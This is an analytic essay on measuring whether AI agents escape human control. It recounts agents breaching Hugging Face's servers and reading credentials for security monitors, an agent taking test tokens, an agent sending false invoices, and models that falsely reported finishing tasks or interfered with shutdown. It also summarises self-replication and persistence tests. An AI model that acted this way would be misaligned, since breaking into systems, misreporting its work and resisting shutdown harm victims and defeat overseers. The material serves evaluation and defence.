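On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed in a public dataset. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The eleven agents that the reviewers' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many stopped together and none had discussed a shared budget running out, but they did not establish the cause. If they are right, an outside process stopped the main coordinators eight days before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

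Hugging Face's security team shut out the remaining agents by cutting off network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's reconstruction, puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the cutoff. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion earlier, but nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents and stated that the company did not know which model the agents used.

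OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, while its agents were still running, to ask as a customer whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine underneath the package store, created an administrator account, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to disable anything, but agents with that access might eventually have made themselves harder to detect or stop.

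On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the week OpenAI took to discover the attack among the main findings of OpenAI's report.

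Stopping everything took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that it had since found.

#### Who could have stopped it

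The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could have halted the agents on any day. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that somebody could even have unplugged the machines. The agents left small programs on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would not have removed these programs, but they would have received no new commands.

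By 13 July Hugging Face knew it was dealing with agents, but it could only keep them out of its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped them everywhere, but didn't know they were the attackers. Hugging Face's records contained some of the evidence that would have linked the agents to OpenAI, since its investigation found the network name of OpenAI's package store. Neither company has explained when anyone recognised the name.

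The agents always had a principal, and they never met the criterion if it requires that no human have the power to halt them. But no one used that power effectively for eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. An evaluator who checked only whether OpenAI could shut them down would have reached the correct answer without noticing the danger.

### Measuring the power to halt

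Four measurements would have caught more of it:

| Measure | Where the clock or count starts | In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | The agent's first unauthorised act | 11.5 days, from renewed internet access to the alert of 19 July |
| Time from decision to full stop | The order to stop | About 4 days, or 10 including the last checkpoint |
| Share of copies reached | All copies that have run since the order | Below 100% on 23 July, though the staff's reports implied a complete shutdown |
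| Parties able to act alone | Everyone who could halt every copy without help | One, OpenAI |

Detection must mean that the news reached someone with the power to act on it. Otherwise, Hugging Face's discovery of the attack would count. An evaluator should also record how long people took to decide what to do and what they decided, because even reasonably quick detection may not lead them to stop the agent. In June, an alert reached OpenAI's staff within about a day of agents seizing administrator credentials, but the staff let the run continue.

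The share of copies reached needs a careful definition, because an agent may start new copies while people are shutting down the old ones. Let $N$ be the number of copies that have run at any time since the order to stop, and $r$ the number still running. The share reached is

$$R = 1 - \frac{r}{N}.$$

If 200 copies are running, responders stop 190, and the remaining ten start 40 more, then $r = 50$ and $N = 240$. The responders have stopped 79% of the copies, although they might report 95% if they count only the original 200. The evaluator should report $r$ with the percentage, since a single running copy could start the rest again.

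Nobody can count copies they don't know about, as the checkpoint of 29 July shows, but an evaluator can estimate how many the responders miss by secretly starting some harmless copies. If the responders find 18 out of 20, they are probably finding about 90% of the real copies too. The estimate will be too high if the planted copies are easier to find than the real ones.

When no party can halt the agent alone, the useful measure is the size of the smallest group that could. If two hosts each run half the copies, that group is both hosts. For The DAO, it was most of a worldwide network. Having more parties who can halt the agent alone isn't always better, because any of them could also stop a useful agent by mistake or out of malice.

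#### A shutdown drill

An operator could obtain all these numbers from a drill. The evaluator starts a known number of copies of the agent on harmless work, spread over the operator's usual hosts, and hides a few from the people who must respond. One copy then does something forbidden but harmless, such as contacting an outside address that belongs to the evaluator. The evaluator records when an alert goes off, when someone works out whose agent it is, when someone orders a stop, and when the last copy ends.

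The evaluator should then keep watching for at least a week, because much cloud software restarts a failed process automatically and a scheduled job might launch the agent again on Monday morning. The evaluator should also monitor whatever the agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

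To count the parties that can stop the agent on their own, the evaluator repeats the drill with one party at a time. For example, the host tries without the owner's password, and then the owner tries without the host's help. To test attribution, the evaluator should also give an outside company only the traces that the agent left on that company's systems, and time how long the company takes to reach someone who can stop the agent.

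Responders should not know the date of a drill in advance. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and Hugging Face describes the agents spreading through its systems over a weekend too. A drill on a weekday morning would make almost any organisation look better prepared than it is.

A good drill result shows that the operator can halt a cooperative agent. Studies of whether models tend to resist shutdown have found that they sometimes interfere with it, which is a reason to expect that a resistant agent would take longer to halt. For an agent like Ines's, where a live drill might be impossible, an evaluator can still read the program to see whether it has a pause command and who holds the key to it.

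### What rules and surveys ask for

The best-known legal requirement for a stop function is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The safe state matters because an agent stopped halfway through moving a patient's records, for example, could do more damage than one that finishes.

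Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, so it covers whether humans know what the system is doing as well as whether they can stop it. But it sets no time limit for stopping the system and doesn't mention copies running elsewhere, so a system could comply with a button that stops one process. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at that stage.

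The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, found several that act autonomously and have no documented way for a user to stop them. These agents may still have a stop function, but a customer who can't find it in an emergency is not much better off than one who doesn't have it. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

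OpenAI's new rules are more demanding than Article 14 on speed. Under the plan in its technical report, automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, but the new rule would have required them to have good grounds for letting it continue. OpenAI says its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is easy to claim when the details of the attack are already known.

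When it published the report, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. It was also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert soon enough. That system would remove the delay in reaching a person, but it would still depend on the monitors detecting a problem.

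## Self-funding

An agent stops running when its server bills go unpaid, even if nobody switches it off. Most agents have an owner who pays these bills, but a self-funding agent pays all its costs from what it earns.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C.$$

$R$ is the agent's revenue over some period, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its average over many repetitions of that period. $C$ is the sum of five costs for the same period: inference (running the model), outside tools such as a paid search service, rented servers and storage, fees on cryptocurrency payments, and retries (repeating failed work). Qu and colleagues write on their project page that an agent meeting this condition no longer needs a sponsor.

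That goes too far, partly because the condition doesn't specify a period. An agent that prepares tax returns might earn all its money in spring, and so break even over the year but not in August. Qu and colleagues accept that intermittent profits may be enough. But an evaluator who chooses the period afterwards can make almost any agent with one profitable week look self-funding. One of their examples is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They don't report what it cost to run or what it earned later.

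The condition also ignores starting capital. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to the price of AI computing, tracks an agent's balance $T$ from one period to the next as

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + R_t - K_t,$$

where $R_t$ is revenue and $K_t$ is operating cost. An agent that starts with a large balance can lose money for years, while a profitable agent that starts with almost nothing may not survive its first bad week. The same balance also buys more or less work as the price of computing changes, so a fall in prices can lengthen an agent's life without any improvement in its business.

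### How a profitable agent goes broke

Suppose an agent earns $900 a month on average, costs $750 a month to run, and starts with a reserve of $1,500. It meets the break-even condition with $150 a month to spare. But its monthly surplus has a standard deviation of $600, so in about two months out of three it ends up somewhere between a $450 loss and a $750 gain. A few bad months in a row could use up the reserve.

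If each month's result is independent of the others, a standard approximation gives the chance that the agent ever runs out of money:

$$P(\text{ruin}) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{2\mu u}{\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2 \times 150 \times 1500}{600^2}\right) = e^{-1.25} \approx 0.29.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average monthly surplus (the drift), $u$ is the reserve, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The agent has about a 29% chance of going broke at some point, even though it is profitable on average. About three-quarters of that risk falls in the first year, before the surpluses have built up. To cut the long-run risk to 1%, the agent would need a reserve of about $5,500, more than seven months' costs.

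The approximation treats the balance as changing smoothly. If the agent could run out only at the end of a month, the figure would be nearer 21%. Real months are not independent, though, which probably raises the risk. An agent that loses its account on the one platform where it sells will have consecutive bad months. Qu and colleagues write that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of money, typically a cryptocurrency token they issue themselves.

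Variation makes profit hard to measure as well. After a year of records, the standard error of this agent's average monthly surplus is about $173, more than the surplus itself. An evaluator would need over five years of records before the average surplus reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A test of self-funding should use the agent's accounts, because an accountant can check whether its income covered its costs in 2026, while any claim that its expected revenue exceeds its costs is a forecast.

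### Costs that never reach the agent's wallet

Now suppose the developer has also been paying $300 a month, on a personal card, for the subscription that gives the agent access to its model.

| | What the agent's wallet shows | With the subscription counted |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly revenue | $900 | $900 |
| Monthly costs | $750 | $1,050 |
| Average monthly surplus | $150 | −$150 |
| Share of costs covered | 120% | 86% |
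| Chance of eventually running out, if the agent pays | About 29% | 100% |

The agent was never self-funding. If it had paid for the subscription itself, it would have lost an average of $150 a month and been certain to run out of money eventually. Its reserve would have lasted about ten months on average. Even a careful audit of the wallet would miss the subsidy, because the $300 never passes through the wallet. The subsidy might be discovered only when the developer dies and the bank cancels the card.

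Free credits from a cloud company have the same effect, and so does unpaid work. An owner who spends an hour fixing a crashed agent is subsidising it, and at $80 an hour that labour would use up more than half of the $150 surplus. An evaluator should price everything the agent uses at what a stranger would pay for it and work out what share of the total the agent's own income covers.

Donations are harder to classify. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that AI agents sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks, asking for money. The agents came from a company called iLands. One of them, Yun, offered paid services but had received no orders in 26 days, and wrote that every action drained its "token budget", the allowance of model use it ran on. Other emails offered the chance to name any street on Earth, and someone who pays for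 that is probably making a gift.

Even a real sale can be partly a gift. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an essay from an agent that was looking for paid work to keep up its token budget. Bronsdon had become curious after an email from the agent drew wide attention on X. The $8 was income, but people may stop paying for the novelty once such emails are common.

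Under the strict definition a donation is a subsidy, but an agent funded by a thousand small gifts doesn't depend on any one donor, unlike one funded by a monthly gift from its developer. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting the share of the agent's costs that its largest backer pays.

### What agents have earned so far

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers give an agent money and tell it to run a business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports one such test from that summer. The lab gave seven agents, each built on a different leading model, a computer, an email address, a bank account with $300 and a way to take card payments. It told them to make as much money as they could and let them run for up to 72 hours.

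The seven agents earned nothing. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $360. The lab also paid around $2,800 for inference, nearly eight times that loss, and this cost did not appear in the agents' bank statements. To break even, each agent would have had to earn roughly $150 a day.

The test also shows that a revenue figure could mislead. Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. If a few had paid without checking, Quinn might have looked profitable. An agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly left out of revenue. The lab halted both runs and voided the invoices after recipients of the agents' emails complained. It supplied the capital, dealt with the failures and would presumably have kept any profit.

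The agents had only three days to build a business from nothing, and most were inactive for the majority of that time. In an earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs started an agent with $350, unlimited model use and an iPhone app that already had 61 users. After 24 hours the agent had $250.50, five more users and no new revenue. The lab was impressed by the agent's engineering, but the agent had spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

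The Remote Labor Index, the best-known test of paid work, measures whether agents can complete freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, but not whether they can find customers. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 success rate of 2.5% for one of the best agents, and newer models very probably do better. But an agent could score highly on projects it is given and still fail to find any of its own. Qu and colleagues also complain that no thorough benchmark counts revenue and costs together.

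An agent running a shop with customers on the premises doesn't have to find them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's trials of having its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first, in 2025, Claude lost money by selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. It did much better some months later, with improved models and a second agent as its "CEO". The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic set up the business and, between the trials, supplied better oversight tools, so the improvement was not Claude's work alone.

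#### OpenLife

The longest of these experiments began in March 2026. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet with no assigned task except, in effect, to keep themselves going. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and running out counted as death. None earned enough to survive, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents alive.

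In mid-June one of the agents, sami, sold a short book of its own essays to a stranger for $5. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. But *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* (2026), a post on sami's blog from ten days before the sale, already put its earnings at $50 and its total spending at $2,370. The post has a donation link, so the $50 may include gifts. Even if sami earned all of it, it covered about 2% of the spending.

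The researchers created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The agents made no profit. The researchers blame this partly on the agents, which were much better at solving problems given to them than at finding problems worth solving, and partly on online phone checks and CAPTCHAs designed for human users.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* leaves out the allowance of $15 a day, without which sami would have run out of money too. It says that the researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, and that sami survived by working like a freelancer. The post warns that its details come from a single thread on X.

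#### Spore.fun and Automaton

Spore.fun, the experiment in which agents hold their own wallets, comes closer to self-funding. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, a company that rents out sealed hardware, launched it in December 2024. Each agent begins by issuing a meme coin, a token that people buy mostly hoping to resell it. The agent promotes the coin on X and pays for its computing from its own holdings. If the coin's total value does not reach $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent is programmed to shut itself down.

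For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the original agent for four months. They collected 17,232 of its posts, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. They counted 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Hu and Rong conclude that self-funding worked as designed, but they report the wallet's balance, not the agent's income or costs. The source of the money is also a problem. Someone who buys a new coin from an agent buys it to resell, much as an investor buys shares, and a company that pays its rent by selling shares hasn't covered its costs from income. Fees that the agent earns when other people trade would be better evidence of self-funding. The survivor had enough capital to do without a sponsor for some time, but that doesn't show that its income covered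 its costs.

Speculators supplied this capital. Trading bots known as snipers bought new coins the instant they appeared, which wiped out a whole generation of agents. Human developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to stop the bots, and Hu and Rong judge that these changes were crucial to the later generations' survival. Profits mostly stayed in the agents' holdings, though some traders also made money. When an agent failed, whatever it had left went into a common fund.

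Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for building agents that must earn the money they run on. The rule in its documentation is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent with plenty of money uses a leading model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and at zero it stops. This should lower the risk of running out of money, because the agent's costs fall when its balance is low, but an agent running on a weaker model may also earn less.

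The documentation describes Automaton's design for a self-funding agent but contains no earnings figures, so it doesn't show that such an agent exists. The person who starts an agent can add money with a single command. Conway Research runs the servers the agents are meant to rent and offers to fix what breaks. The agent's income goes into its own wallet, and the documentation mentions no payment to its creator.

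COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that an agent has the strongest reason to break Automaton's rules against deceiving people when its balance is close to zero. The worry is reasonable, but an agent may deceive people even without the threat of shutdown. Quinn sent its invoices while Bottleneck Labs was paying for its inference, and it had been instructed only to make money.

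No agent in these experiments has a published record of covering all its costs. Published results probably understate what agents can earn, because the owner of a profitable trading agent has good reason to keep its accounts private, and developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments.

### Dependence and direction

An agent that earns nothing can still run without a sponsor if it has a reserve. With $18,000 in its wallet and costs of $750 a month, it can run for two years. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) simulated a fleet of servers that pay their own rent in bitcoin. When the fleet had starting funds but no income, it spent the money as planned and expired on a predictable schedule. An evaluator should therefore report both how long an agent's reserve would last and what share of its costs it earns.

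Interest makes the line between capital and income hard to draw. At 4% a year, an endowment of $225,000 yields $9,000, which covers costs of $750 a month. If interest counts as income, an agent with that endowment is self-funding without doing any work. An agent given the same sum in a currency that pays no interest is not self-funding, even though it too could keep running for decades.

An agent on stolen computing power doesn't need income either. Its revenue and costs are both zero, so it meets the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues. It fails the stricter definition because the victim is subsidising it unwillingly, but it has no sponsor who could decide to stop paying. Agents have already taken things they needed for a task. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports a mild case involving tokens meant for testing.

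A profitable agent can still have an ordinary principal. Hu and Fangting imagine an owner whose agent pays for its own inference and sends over the surplus every Friday. The owner sets the agent's objective and holds the keys. Similarly, a good salesperson brings in more than they cost and still takes orders from their employer.

An owner who collects every surplus also keeps the agent dependent. In the example with a $1,500 reserve, if the owner takes everything above that amount, the reserve can never grow. A run of bad months is then certain to exhaust it eventually, and the agent will need the owner to refill it. If the agent kept its profits, it would have about a 71% chance of never running out.

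People who fund an agent can also direct it without running it from day to day. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a Spore.fun agent's coin vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. The agents' accounts would show the money these holders brought in, but not their votes.

Self-funding is therefore evidence about dependence. If an agent has covered its full costs for a year and has a large reserve, its owner probably can't stop it just by withholding money, and it may well keep running if the owner dies or loses interest. An evaluator can test this more directly by asking the owner to stop all payments and repairs for a few months. If the agent stops, it needed the help. Continued operation is weaker evidence of independence, because the agent may have earned unusually well in those months or someone else may be paying.

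Self-funding does not show who directs an agent. An owner who has not paid the agent's bills in years may still choose what it sells and where its profits go. To find out, an evaluator has to look at the instructions the agent receives.

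## Persistence after deployment ends

An agent meets the fourth criterion if it, or copies descended from it, keeps running after the authority to run it has lapsed. Qu and colleagues use "persistence" differently, for a system that can move or copy itself between machines so that no single party can easily shut it down. An agent could have that ability without meeting the criterion, if an attentive owner still authorizes it to run. An agent left running on a prepaid server after its owner dies meets the criterion even if it can't copy itself. To apply the criterion, an evaluator needs the date the authority lapsed and a description of what kept running afterward.

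### Dating the end of deployment

Suppose Henrik, who repairs furniture, has an agent that answers customers' emails and books collections. Five events in one year could each count as the end of its deployment:

| Event | Date | Reason to treat it as the end |
|---|---|---|
| Henrik gives his last instruction | 2 March | He never directs the agent again |
| The agent's key to his booking system expires | 30 April | The permission he gave had a stated end |
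| Henrik dies | 9 May | A dead person can't authorise anything |
| His executor tells the agent to stop | 20 June | Someone with authority withdraws it |
| The prepaid server rent runs out | 31 December | The host no longer has a contract to run the agent |

If the agent crashed permanently on 1 June, it had persisted for 91 days, 32 days, 23 days or not at all, depending on which event the evaluator treats as the end of deployment.

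The time of withdrawal is the easiest to identify because someone withdraws authority on purpose. But the executor's message could go unread for a week, and it is unclear whether the agent's authority ends when she sends the message or when the agent processes it.

A credential's expiry time establishes to the second when an agent lost access, but not when its principal stopped wanting it to work. Companies let keys expire for routine security reasons while they still want the agent to work, and many keys stay valid for years after anyone wants the agent running. Henrik's agent could no longer book collections after 30 April, but it could still answer emails, and Henrik may have meant to renew the key.

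When an owner forgets a server that is running an agent, no single event marks the abandonment. The evidence is a lack of logins and instructions, and an owner who has been silent for six months may have forgotten the agent or may just be happy with it. If he logs in during the seventh month, his authority probably never lapsed. Abandonment can therefore be dated only in hindsight, if at all.

A death certificate records when an owner died, but the agent may have no way to learn that date. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional standard in which every agent subscribes to a registry of deaths, then looked for ways to abuse it. Bribed witnesses could declare a living owner dead so that an accomplice inherits her agents. Someone who holds a dead owner's keys could suppress the report and keep the profits. They propose requiring several independent witnesses and a waiting period in which the supposedly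 dead person can object. This makes the date more reliable, but the agent learns it later. A dead-man switch, which treats a missed check-in as a death, needs no witnesses but could mistake a long hospital stay for a death.

Authority can also return. If Henrik's executor had decided on 20 June to keep the business open, the agent would have had a principal again after six weeks without one.

It is sensible to report the earliest and latest dates that someone could reasonably defend as the end of deployment. For Henrik's agent these are 2 March and 20 June. The date the prepaid server rental runs out is too late, because prepayment shows only that nobody has cancelled. An agent still running on 21 June has persisted on any reasonable view, and one that stopped between the two dates is a disputed case.

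### What has to survive

A process, or running program, is the simplest thing to look for but the least durable, since restarting the computer ends it. When a server restarts and launches the agent again, the process is new, but few people would call it a new agent. A surviving process also may not be an agent. The small programs that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers could have kept checking for commands long after the model stopped, without being able to plan anything.

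The survival of a model's weights is too broad a test of whether an agent persists. Thousands of people may have a copy of a downloadable model, so an agent built on it would count as persisting even after its owner had deleted everything else. Other agents never possess any weights because they rent a model over the internet, and the company that runs the model can replace it with a newer one overnight.

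An agent's stored memory, which includes its instructions, its notes and often its keys, comes closer to distinguishing it from other agents built on the same model. An agent is dormant when its memory is on a disk but no model is reading it, and an evaluator should record this state separately because somebody could start the agent again. Other agents can also obtain the memory. In the OpenAI incident, a second group of agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind, but the earlier agents did not persist in the second group, because it had found the keys on its own.

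The fourth candidate is a line of copies, which Qu and colleagues call a lineage. The agent treats each machine as disposable. It rents a new one and sends over its keys, policies and memory, and the copy continues from there. The lineage can continue after every original process has ended.

A workable rule is to count a running program as a descendant if the agent, or an earlier descendant, started it and gave it the agent's goal and credentials. The rule includes a copy that uses a different model. It excludes a stranger's agent built on the same weights, and the second group of agents in the OpenAI incident. Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a copy whose instructions have changed so much over ten generations that it shares only a wallet with the original agent.

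### Drift

Hu and Fangting predict that an agent without a principal would drift gradually. It would behave as usual at first, but nobody would reverse small changes in its behaviour, and those that helped it pay its bills would tend to last. Eventually, behaviour that kept the agent running would replace the purpose its owner wrote down.

The comparison with feral animals extends beyond the law of abandonment. Feral populations develop in new directions rather than returning to the form of their wild ancestors. They also do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. On this view, a feral agent would be dangerous because of the skills its owner gave it.

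This is speculative design, and Hu and Fangting did not follow any real agent through its owner's death. They played a game in which one side proposes rules to keep every agent under human control and the other looks for ways to defeat them. They played both sides in dialogue with language models, and the game ends with an agent that invents its own owner. Spore.fun, the real experiment they draw on, does not test the claim. Its developers were present and intervening while the agents' views diverged, so the lack of a principal did not cause the divergence.

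The mechanism also depends on conditions that many agents won't meet. A market can select among variants only if there are several, so a single agent with no copies is not under selection in the way that feral cats are. When a company retires a model, an unmaintained agent that relies on it is more likely to get an error message than to start behaving differently, so many abandoned agents will probably just break. Drift seems most plausible for an agent that can repair and copy itself.

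Drift from original instructions may also affect agents that have principals. Hu and Fangting leave open how much of an owner's purpose would survive a succession of heirs and model upgrades. A direct test would run two groups of identical agents for several months, with a person correcting one group every week, and compare how often each group still followed its original instructions.

### When a line of copies dies out

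Qu and colleagues give a condition under which a line of copies can last:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

The first term is the rate at which new working copies appear, and the second is the rate at which hosts or others remove them. The condition is correct for averages, but a line with few copies can lose them all before it has time to grow.

A birth–death model, which biologists use for small populations, shows how likely that is. Suppose each copy starts new copies at a rate of $\lambda = 0.5$ a day, and outsiders remove each copy at a rate of $\mu = 0.4$ a day. The condition holds, and the average number of copies doubles about every seven days.

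Let $q$ be the probability that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is a takedown with probability $\mu/(\lambda+\mu) = 4/9$, which ends the line. Otherwise the copy spawns first. There are then two copies, each with its own line, and both lines must die out, which has probability $q^2$. So

$$q = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,q^2.$$

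The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = \mu/\lambda = 0.8$. The smaller solution is correct when $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu$, so the line has an 80% chance of dying out even though it satisfies the condition. With ten copies, the probability that all ten lines die out is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11.

The same model gives the chance that no copy is left after a given time:

| Time since the start | Starting from one copy | Starting from ten copies |
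|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2% | Almost zero |
| One day | 28% | Almost zero |
| One week | 67% | 2% |
| 30 days | 79% | 10% |
| Ever | 80% | 11% |

Most lines that die out do so in the first week or two. A line that reaches a few dozen copies will very probably last, as long as the rates stay the same.

That is a large assumption, and the model depends on several others. Every copy spawns new copies and disappears at the same rates, whatever its age or host, and these events happen independently and one at a time. New copies work immediately, and the line of copies never runs out of money or machines.

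Independence is the least realistic of these. If ten copies rent from one company, the company can remove them all in a minute by closing the account, so ten copies are hardly safer than one. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary takedowns, an event such as a software update that all the hosts install removes every copy at once, on average every 100 days. The line would then be certain to die out eventually, however fast it grew between events. Defenders also learn, so the takedown rate is likely to rise once someone has noticed the line, though an agent that adapts could lower it again.

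A line can also last through a fixed period without satisfying the condition. With the two rates swapped, 10,000 copies would shrink to an average of about 500 after a month, and the average would take three months to reach one. An evaluator should therefore report the starting number of copies and the length of the period along with the rates.

### What replication tests have measured

Evaluators have mostly tested whether an agent can copy itself at all. *RepliBench*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, divided this into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while evading human control. It tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks in a sealed environment with imitations of many outside services.

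The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest form. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds 7% of the time would pass if attempts are independent, and a real agent might not get ten attempts before someone noticed. The models were good at buying computing power and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at faking identity documents and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

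AISI cautioned that a model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate, but a model that passes all of them might still fail to put them together. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 41% of the time. The results could also understate ability, because some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had never begun. These figures are for models from early 2025, and later tests of the whole process gave much higher ones.

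#### Palisade's chain of copies

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested self-replication from start to finish. An agent had to break into another computer through a security flaw and set up a working model there, along with a copy of its own scaffold and instructions. Agents running on Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves in 6% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the best results a year earlier had been 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's.

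The 81% success rate should be interpreted cautiously because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen's weights, not its own. Its successor would be a Qwen agent, with Qwen's lower success rate, and the survival of a line depends on how well the successors can replicate.

Palisade also showed that copies can continue the process. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which a Qwen agent that started in the United States left working copies in Canada, Finland and India, with each successful step taking about 50 minutes. If every copy kept up that pace, defenders would have to remove copies within 50 minutes on average to stop their number from growing.

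A line of copies outside the experiment would face harder conditions. As the website Live in the Future points out, the target computers had flaws that a competent administrator would have repaired and processors suited to running a model. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, and no human reviewed the agents' commands. An agent on the open internet would first have to find such machines. It would also have to transfer the model's weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at standard precision for a model with 27 billion parameters. Somebody might notice the transfer, or the processor's owner might notice that it was in use.

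#### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Large models need data centres, whose owners can turn them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, asked whether small models could do without data centres. They conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They think the copies would spread slowly, doubling over a period of days, but would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point.

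In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. In another, a model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box held a piece of the model because none had enough memory for all of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 1,400 an hour, which is perhaps two or three pages of text. At that speed, an agent might need most of a day for work that takes an ordinary agent a few minutes.

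The main experiment used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices behind a firewall. The agent started on one and had to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

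Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model on new hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A line of copies could therefore get better at copying itself through its memory, without any change to its weights.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline claimed. The researchers' software launched the agents, the instructions told the agents to spread, and the target machines required no password. Some of these points matter less than Kurtzer suggests. A person who released such a program on purpose would also launch it and tell it to spread, so the instruction limits what the test shows about whether agents tend to spread, but not about whether they can. The missing passwords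 do inflate the result, which Zhou and Freeman call an upper bound on real-world success.

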